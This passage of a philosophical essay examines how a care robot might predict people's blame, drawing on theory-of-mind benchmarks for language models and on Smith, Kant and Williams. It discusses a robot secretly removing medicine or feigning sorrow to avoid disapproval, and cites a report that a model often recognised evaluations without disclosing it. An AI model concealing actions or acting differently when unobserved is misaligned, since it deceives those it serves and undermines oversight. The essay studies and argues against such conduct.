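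The kind of error also matters. You et al. examined the direct answers of two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When the models were asked what one person thought another believed, most of their wrong answers gave the second person's actual belief. A robot that made this mistake would assume Otto knew it had read the recall notice, and so would expect no blame.

People find such questions difficult too. In a small pilot study, participants who could not reread the stories answered a third of all questions correctly, and about 9% of those with four or five levels of nested belief. A robot that reasons perfectly about deeply nested beliefs may therefore attribute thoughts to Otto that he will never have, which is another form of the logical omniscience problem.

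Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, found that language models often treated private knowledge as shared, the same assumption that Bolander warned robot designers against. In their game, two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list without communicating, and each plays someone with a particular profession. In one version, only the first player knows the other's profession, so both should choose the word that fits the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time, but most of the 14 models succeeded in only 20–30% of games. They usually failed because the first player overlooked what the second did not know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge.

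Results also vary widely between models. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people outscored Claude Opus 4.1 by 18 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21, but GPT-5 outscored people by about 25. The study is about planning and acting to get others to believe something, a skill the care robot could use to explain its actions or hide them.

### Combining language models with logic

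*DEL-ToM* uses a simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic to label each reasoning step in 20,000 training examples as right or wrong. A language model learns from these labels to score reasoning steps. For each new story, a separate small model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning, and the scores help to select an answer. With this method, the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose from 47.4% to 81.0% on Hi-ToM, but a gain on that test is weak evidence of reasoning about four distinct levels of belief.

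Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, use the symbolic part while the system is answering. GPT-4o translates a story into a list of actions, a program checks which of them are possible and tracks what changes, and GPT-4o then answers the question. The results were:

| Test | GPT-4o reasoning step by step | GPT-4o with the program | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
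| MMToM-QA | 61.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FanToM | 45.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

The improvement is more striking because GPT-4o is an old model. Many of the apparent failures to understand minds in these tests are failures to keep track of events.

Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 of the remaining errors. In 13, the record of events was wrong. In the other 27, the record was right but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, but GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips. Better records will not fix such errors about motives, which those who judge a robot's actions also make.

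The most promising way to predict blame seems to be to have a language model record who saw what and a logical program work out the nested beliefs from that record. The robot can then check the record behind each prediction, and may find that the model wrongly listed Otto as a witness. No study described here has tested such a system on verdicts.

### An objection to inferring hidden states

All these systems infer what someone believes and use that to predict what they will do or say. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Malte Jung argues that most social interaction works differently. Jung criticises three assumptions behind the usual approach: that behaviour gets its meaning from hidden mental states, that understanding others requires inference rather than taking part in the interaction, and that a passive observer has all the information needed.

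Jung draws on research into conversation to argue that people establish what an action means by how they respond to it. A raised hand may become a greeting when the other person waves back. A robot should therefore use its own actions to test how people interpret them, and repair any misunderstanding. Jung also points out that language models produce sensible replies just by predicting what comes next.

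This criticism is reasonable, because the care robot has so far calculated Otto's verdict as if the meaning of taking the packet were fixed in advance. But suppose he says "Hey!" as the robot reaches into the cabinet. With the same initial beliefs, the robot could stop and hold the packet out to him, which he may see as an attempt to help, or keep going, which he may see as theft.

The best reply is that blame is a special case, because people who assign blame do attribute hidden states. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, whether the agent knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. A robot that wants to predict blame therefore has to model the beliefs people attribute to it, even if attributing beliefs is a poor way to understand a greeting. Many of the people who judge an action also take no part in the interaction. Nora was out when the robot took the packet, so the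 robot could not use her response as a guide. Nor can the robot destroy the medicine just to see how people respond, because it cannot undo the destruction.

The robot also does not have to assume that the states it attributes are real in any deep sense. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) describes attributing such states as a practical response to uncertainty, which people use when the situation alone does not explain what someone did. The theory derives "belief-like states" from what a person encountered, in what order and from whom. If Sam sees a bag labelled "chocolate", she will think it contains chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has told her it is full of popcorn. The theory also limits how many levels of belief a person reasons through, because each further level takes effort and may explain little more.

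Jung accepts that theory of mind explains some situations. These probably include predicting the verdict of someone who was absent or who will judge the act later. When Otto is in the room, the robot can use its prediction as a first guess and start with an action it can undo. It could open the cabinet, say that the medicine has been recalled, and wait to see what he does before taking the packet.

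## Whether a robot should act on anticipated judgement

Even a robot that could predict every verdict perfectly would have to decide how much those verdicts should matter. It could ignore them and do whatever its designers consider right. The case for paying attention to them has three premises:

1. The way people see a robot's conduct affects them, and somebody may owe them a justification for it.
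2. The way they see it depends on what they believe about it.
3. A robot that has to treat people well must take those effects into account and help to provide the justification.

If all three are true, the robot needs to predict what people will believe about its conduct and how they will judge it.

The claim about effects is easy to accept. If Otto thinks the robot has stolen his medicine, he may lose sleep, hide his other medicines or refuse its help, even though it protected him. The claim about justification is more disputable, because a robot may not be able to owe anyone anything. *Williams's Defense of Shame as a Moral Emotion* (Fussi, 2015) describes the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that accountability puts people on an equal footing. Each can ask the other to answer for their actions, and each can defend their own. Few people would say that a care robot has this standing,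 but the people who built it and put it in Otto's home do. They can therefore owe him a justification, and the robot is often the only one there to give it.

The second premise is only partly true. Stuart and Kneer found that what an agent knew strongly affects how much people blame it. But Laakasuo and Palomäki (2021) report in *Moral Uncanny Valley* that a robot's creepy or likeable appearance also affects how people judge its moral decisions. Two robots could therefore do the same thing for the same known reasons and get different verdicts, which makes verdicts harder to predict but no less important.

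As for the third premise, designers could replace predictions with a fixed rule, such as that the robot must always explain itself before it touches someone's belongings. That would have helped with Otto. But a robot that explained itself every time it moved a cup would be annoying, and the rule doesn't specify what to explain. Otto needs to hear that the robot had already read the recall notice, which a designer might not anticipate. So prediction is very useful for treating people well, though perhaps not necessary.

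The conclusion is also fairly modest, because the robot can predict a judgement without acting on it. A doctor should know that a child will hate an injection, but should often give it anyway.

### Whether appearances are enough

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, gives appearances a much larger role. On the standard account, an agent is morally responsible only if it acts freely and knows what it is doing, which requires certain mental states. We can't verify that a robot has these states, but strictly speaking we can't verify that other people have them either, and in practice we blame people according to how they appear to us. Coeckelbergh concludes that we can likewise give a robot *virtual* responsibility to the extent that it appears to be a moral agent. Its designers need only create that appearance, just as a good actor need not feel what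 the character feels.

In 2009, Coeckelbergh thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that we should blame designers and users until one did. Many participants in the experiments described earlier were willing to blame a robot, so some robots may now appear to be moral agents.

On this view, Otto's verdict comes close to settling whether the robot is responsible, but Otto is wrong about what the robot knew. Coeckelbergh can reply that some reconstructions of an event are better than others, and that courts can tell them apart without direct access to anyone's mind. But it is hard to say what makes one reconstruction better except that it fits the facts more closely.

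Robots also differ from people in that we can inspect their records, which weakens the argument. We can't inspect Nora's memory to check whether she had read the notice, but the log can show whether the robot had received and processed it before opening the cabinet. So for condition (2), we often don't have to rely on appearances. Coeckelbergh's point still holds for consciousness and freedom, which the log can't establish.

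Relying on appearances also tempts designers to shape them for effect. According to *Social Robots and Society*, some researchers consider treating robots as if they had human qualities a mistake that can lead to deception, while others think it can be useful or fitting. Suppose the care robot hangs its head after taking the packet, and Otto forgives it because it looks sorry. Looking sorry seems a bad way to reduce blame, because it would work just as well for a robot that had taken good medicine to free up shelf space.

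### Wanting approval and deserving it

One objection to acting on predicted verdicts is that a robot that seeks approval may get it by concealment or manipulation. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, explains why by distinguishing praise from *praiseworthiness*. People want others to approve of them, but they also want to deserve approval, even if nobody ever gives it. They likewise dread both blame and *blameworthiness*. Smith thinks the desire for approval alone would only have made people want to seem fit for society, and would have led them to "the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice".

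A planner whose only goal is that Otto should not disapprove has the equivalent of this first desire and nothing more.

Smith also gives a reason why even someone who cares a lot about the verdict shouldn't manipulate the judge. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his lawsuit, but he can't learn from their decision whether he was in the right. If he had sued only to find that out, he would never have bribed them. A robot that shapes Otto's beliefs to get his approval likewise makes his approval useless as a sign that it acted well. This would be a problem for designers who used his reactions to check or improve its conduct.

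But wanting approval isn't always suspect. Harcourt (2016), in *Moral Emotion, Autonomy and the 'Extended Mind'*, contrasts a plagiarist who enjoys applause for a stolen work with an author who wants applause for a good one. The plagiarist wants applause for its own sake and passes off the work to get it. The honest author wants it for the same reason the audience gives it, which is that they all think the work is good. Harcourt concludes that only some kinds of dependence on other people's judgement are failures of autonomy. The objection therefore applies to a robot that seeks approval for its own sake, but not to one that values Otto's approval as a sign that it has treated him well.

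In his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, Immanuel Kant proposed a test that can catch many plans like the plagiarist's. The test is to imagine announcing the *maxim* of an action, meaning the policy behind it, to everyone. If the announcement would defeat the policy's purpose or inevitably provoke universal opposition, acting on the policy is unjust. For example, a state might plan to break its promises to other states whenever its survival depends on doing so. If it announced this, no other state would form an alliance with it, so the policy fails the test.

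The robot's concealment plan also fails. Its policy would be something like "I take patients' medicine while they are out, so that they can't object". If Otto heard this, he would lock the cabinet. The policy "I explain why before I take anything" works better if the robot announces it, because Otto can then trust that his cabinet is as he left it.

Since the test applies to policies, it doesn't forbid all secrets. The father who hides his daughter's birthday present can admit that parents hide presents until the day, and she will still be surprised by what she gets.

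The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *hypothetical publicity* because the announcement only has to be imaginable. It contrasts Kant's position with that of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought an act could be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly. A care robot built on Sidgwick's view might secretly remove the packet whenever that led to the best results, and its owners could never be sure when it was doing so.

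Kant meant the test for law and politics. *Making the Ideal Real* argues that his moral philosophy also contains a duty not to keep our maxims secret, which would extend the test to everyday conduct. Christine Korsgaard holds that we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when facing evil, but *Making the Ideal Real* argues that being open about our maxims is itself a way to deal with evil. Such openness seems reasonable for a robot in an ordinary home, but less so for someone hiding a victim from a killer.

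The test has two other weaknesses. Kant admits that a policy can pass it and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. If Otto could not leave his bed, a robot could announce that it takes whatever it likes from his cabinet and still do so. The test may also reject acceptable actions. Kant concludes from it that rebellion is wrong even against a tyrant, since rebels have to keep their intentions secret. The test is therefore better used as a warning sign than as a complete standard.

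### When nobody is watching

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, who looks like a good man until he finds a ring that makes him invisible. He then commits all sorts of crimes. Glaucon uses the story to argue that people obey the law only because they fear punishment.

A robot that considers only actual blame has no more reason to behave well when it is alone than Gyges had when his ring made him invisible. If the judge will never believe that the robot did the act, condition (1) fails, and the robot predicts no disapproval however badly it behaves. Good conduct must not depend on being watched, especially since language models often suspect that they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in 2026 but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

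Philosophers have similarly complained that shame concerns only appearances, because ashamed people worry about losing face, whereas guilty people examine what they did. Bernard Williams rejected this complaint in his 1993 book *Shame and Necessity*. As Fussi explains, Williams argued that even Homer's heroes, whose society was supposedly governed by shame, did not need an actual audience. Achilles proudly refuses the gifts that the other Greeks offer him, and we can't imagine him creeping back at night to steal them, even if he were certain that nobody would see.

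Williams explains this with an *internalised other*, an imagined observer whose reactions matter to Achilles when he is alone. The observer represents a standard that the person accepts, as well as the threat of criticism. Nausicaa, for example, worries about gossip if people see her with Odysseus, but she adds that she herself would think badly of a girl who behaved like that. She has internalised the standard that the gossips would judge her by.

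Williams describes the internalised other as "potentially somebody rather than nobody". This observer also represents more than the agent's own opinions, because it reflects how real people would react and how the agent would have to live with them afterwards.

*Shame, Guilt, and the "Morality System"* (Harcourt, 2023) argues that Williams ties shame too closely to being seen. Harcourt compares two students. One is ashamed because a teacher accidentally sees her undressing through a window. The other is ashamed because the teacher catches her cheating in an exam. There is nothing wrong with being undressed, so the first student would have had no reason for shame if nobody had seen her. The second still would have, because cheating is shameful whether or not anyone sees it.

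Harcourt still considers the second kind of shame social, because it depends on values that people share. He compares it to how we use technical words, relying on experts to determine their meaning even though we rarely consult them.

*Shame and the Ethical in Williams* finds a further tension between what Williams takes shame essentially to be and the role he expects it to play in ethical life. This tension doesn't affect the robot, which needs only the internalised observer, not the emotion or Williams's theory of it. In the possible-worlds model, the robot can change Otto's link from the actual world so that it leads back to that same world. Otto then knows, in the model, what the robot did and what it believed. The robot can predict his verdict in the usual way, even if the real Otto is asleep or will never find out. Smith recommends much the same thing when he says that a person with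 a good conscience thinks about how others *would* regard him "if they were better informed".

An internal judge can still be wrong. Harcourt (2016) describes Albertine, who grew up in a strictly religious household and no longer believes. She still feels so guilty about reading in bed on Sunday mornings that she does housework instead. Though no one is watching, she obeys values she has given up. A robot could make a similar mistake if it relied on a record of what Otto objected to last year. The robot should have real people it can check with, as Harcourt's speakers do for their technical words.

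### Judges who are misinformed or prejudiced

Acting on people's verdicts may also seem wrong because people are often badly informed or unfair. If they are badly informed, the robot can inform them, preferably before it acts. Smith observes that people usually believe a man who turns down praise he hasn't earned, but may doubt him when he denies a crime. Otto may likewise doubt a robot that explains itself only after he has found the cabinet empty.

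Prejudice is more difficult, because more facts may not help. Williams answers that only some people's opinions carry weight. Among the Greeks at Troy, the wise Nestor's opinion mattered but the despised Thersites's did not. But in a passage that Fussi quotes, Williams points out that the Trojan hero Hector fears criticism from someone inferior to him because he thinks it would be *true*. The robot therefore shouldn't dismiss an objection just because of who makes it.

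Montes Sánchez (2015), in *Shame and the Internalized Other*, reports another objection, from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun. People who suffer racist or sexist contempt sometimes feel ashamed, although they firmly reject the views behind it. If we can feel shame only before people we respect, these victims must respect their oppressors, which Calhoun finds unacceptable. She suggests that an opinion can have social weight without being evidence of what is true. Montes Sánchez thinks that everyone has some power to shame us by default, and that withdrawing this power usually takes effort.

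Calhoun's distinction is useful for a robot even if Montes Sánchez is right about shame. A prejudiced neighbour's disapproval can have effects the robot should take into account, such as an argument on the doorstep, but the robot shouldn't treat the disapproval as evidence that it did something wrong.

But the robot shouldn't be too quick to decide that its critics are prejudiced, or it would resemble the people who get rid of guilt by dropping someone from their Significant Others. Smith suggests a way to decide how much to learn from other people's opinions, which he says matter to us in proportion to our uncertainty about our own judgement. According to him, mathematicians care little about how the public receives their discoveries because they can be sure that they are right, whereas poets can hardly ever be sure and suffer from the slightest criticism. The robot can be sure whether the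 recall covers Otto's batch, and his anger is no evidence about it. It is harder to be sure whether opening his cabinet without asking was tactless, and Otto's reaction may be the best evidence there is.

### Modelling minds as an intrusion

To predict Otto's verdict, the robot has to keep track of what he has seen, what he believes about it and what he cares about. He may reasonably dislike this, even if the robot never tells anyone. A nurse also forms impressions of her patients, but she forgets most of those impressions and can't copy them. The robot's record of Otto's beliefs could end up with an insurer or a relative.

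One reply is that refusing to model people can also wrong them. A robot that doesn't model Otto's beliefs would take away his medicine in front of him without a word. The robot can also limit the information it collects. It needs to know whether Otto saw it take the packet and whether he has heard about the recall, but it doesn't need to guess what he thinks of his family. It can ask about his preferences instead of inferring them, and it can delete its model of him once the matter is settled.

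Kant's test also applies to what the robot infers about Otto. If telling him about an inference would make him want to stop it, the robot should not make that inference. Designers could let Otto see the model and switch it off. If he switched it off, the robot would fall back on a fixed rule of explaining first.

These measures only partly answer the objection. The most important thing to know about Otto may be how much he values his privacy, and the robot can't learn this by observing him without invading his privacy a little. Someone with dementia may also be unable to understand the model or consent to it.

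### Four uses of a predicted verdict

Most of these objections depend on what the robot does with its prediction. It could use a predicted verdict in four ways:

- **As a veto.** It never does anything that it expects a judge to disapprove of.
- **As a cost.** It subtracts some amount for expected disapproval when it compares plans.
- **As a signal that an explanation is due.** It chooses its action on other grounds, but explains the action first if it expects disapproval.
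- **As the verdict of a fully informed judge.** It predicts what the judge would think if they knew everything relevant, including what the robot did and believed, and acts only if they would approve.

We can try each of them on three cases. The first is Otto's recalled medicine. In the second, nobody is at home, and the robot could throw away *good* medicine to free up a shelf. Otto would think he had mislaid the packet, and nobody would find out. In the third, a neighbour wants the robot to turn Nora away because she is foreign, although he knows that she is well qualified and that Otto needs her.

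| Use | Recalled medicine | Wrong that nobody will discover | Prejudiced neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | Fails: allows secret removal | Fails: allows the wrong | Fails: keeps Nora out |
| Cost | Fails: prefers secret removal | Fails: adds no cost | Fails if enough neighbours object |
| Signal | Works if Otto will see the removal | Fails: gives no signal | Works: the robot explains and lets Nora in |
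| Fully informed judge | Works if Otto expects carers to explain | Works | Fails unless the judge is also impartial |

The veto is the worst of the four because it blocks good actions that people dislike and allows bad ones they don't know about. It may also block every action when several judges disagree.

Treating disapproval as a penalty rewards concealment, even though it seems more reasonable. Suppose that getting rid of the unsafe medicine is worth 10 points, the effort of explaining subtracts 1, and Otto's disapproval subtracts 3. Removing the packet silently in front of him scores 10 − 3 = 7, explaining first scores 10 − 1 = 9, and removing it secretly scores 10. A higher penalty would not help, since the secret plan causes no disapproval. In the neighbour's case, if letting Nora in is worth 10 and each objection subtracts 3, one neighbour can't keep her out, but four can, because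 10 − 12 = −2. The robot would then be enforcing the prejudice of the largest group.

Using the verdict as a signal avoids this, because the neighbours' objections affect only what the robot says. But the signal depends on what people will actually believe, so the robot gets no signal when nobody is watching. The signal also doesn't stop the robot from carrying out a bad action it has already chosen, and only makes it explain itself to anyone who might object.

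Using a fully informed judge solves the problem of undiscovered wrongs, because the informed Otto knows where his medicine went. In the first case, he knows that the medicine was unsafe, so he doesn't accuse the robot of harming him, but he also knows whether it told him. He will reject the secret plan if he thinks that carers should explain themselves. But if he cares only about his health, he will approve of it, and the robot would have no reason to tell the real Otto, who will find the cabinet empty and may be frightened.

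The neighbour knows all the relevant facts and still disapproves, which shows why Smith's ideal spectator has to be impartial and not just well informed. To test for impartiality, the robot could repeat the prediction with one detail changed, so that Nora comes from the neighbour's own country. If the predicted verdict changes, the robot should ignore the original one when it decides what is right. Somebody has to specify which details should make no difference. Designers can take some from anti-discrimination law, but others will be controversial.

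None of the four is enough by itself, but two of them work well together. The robot can use an informed and impartial judge to decide which actions are acceptable, and the verdicts it expects from real people to decide what to explain and to whom. If several plans are acceptable, it can choose the one it expects to upset people least. Smith describes a wise man in a similar way, as someone who carefully avoids even the appearance of guilt, but never by doing something he considers blameworthy.

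The order of these steps matters. If the robot reduced disapproval first, it would choose the secret plan before consulting the ideal judge.

The robot also should not dismiss every objection as a misunderstanding. Suppose it has told Otto everything about the recall, and he understands but still tells it to leave his cabinet alone. He is now about as well informed as a judge can be, and unlike the neighbour, he is deciding about his own medicine. The robot should probably leave the packet where it is and call Nora.
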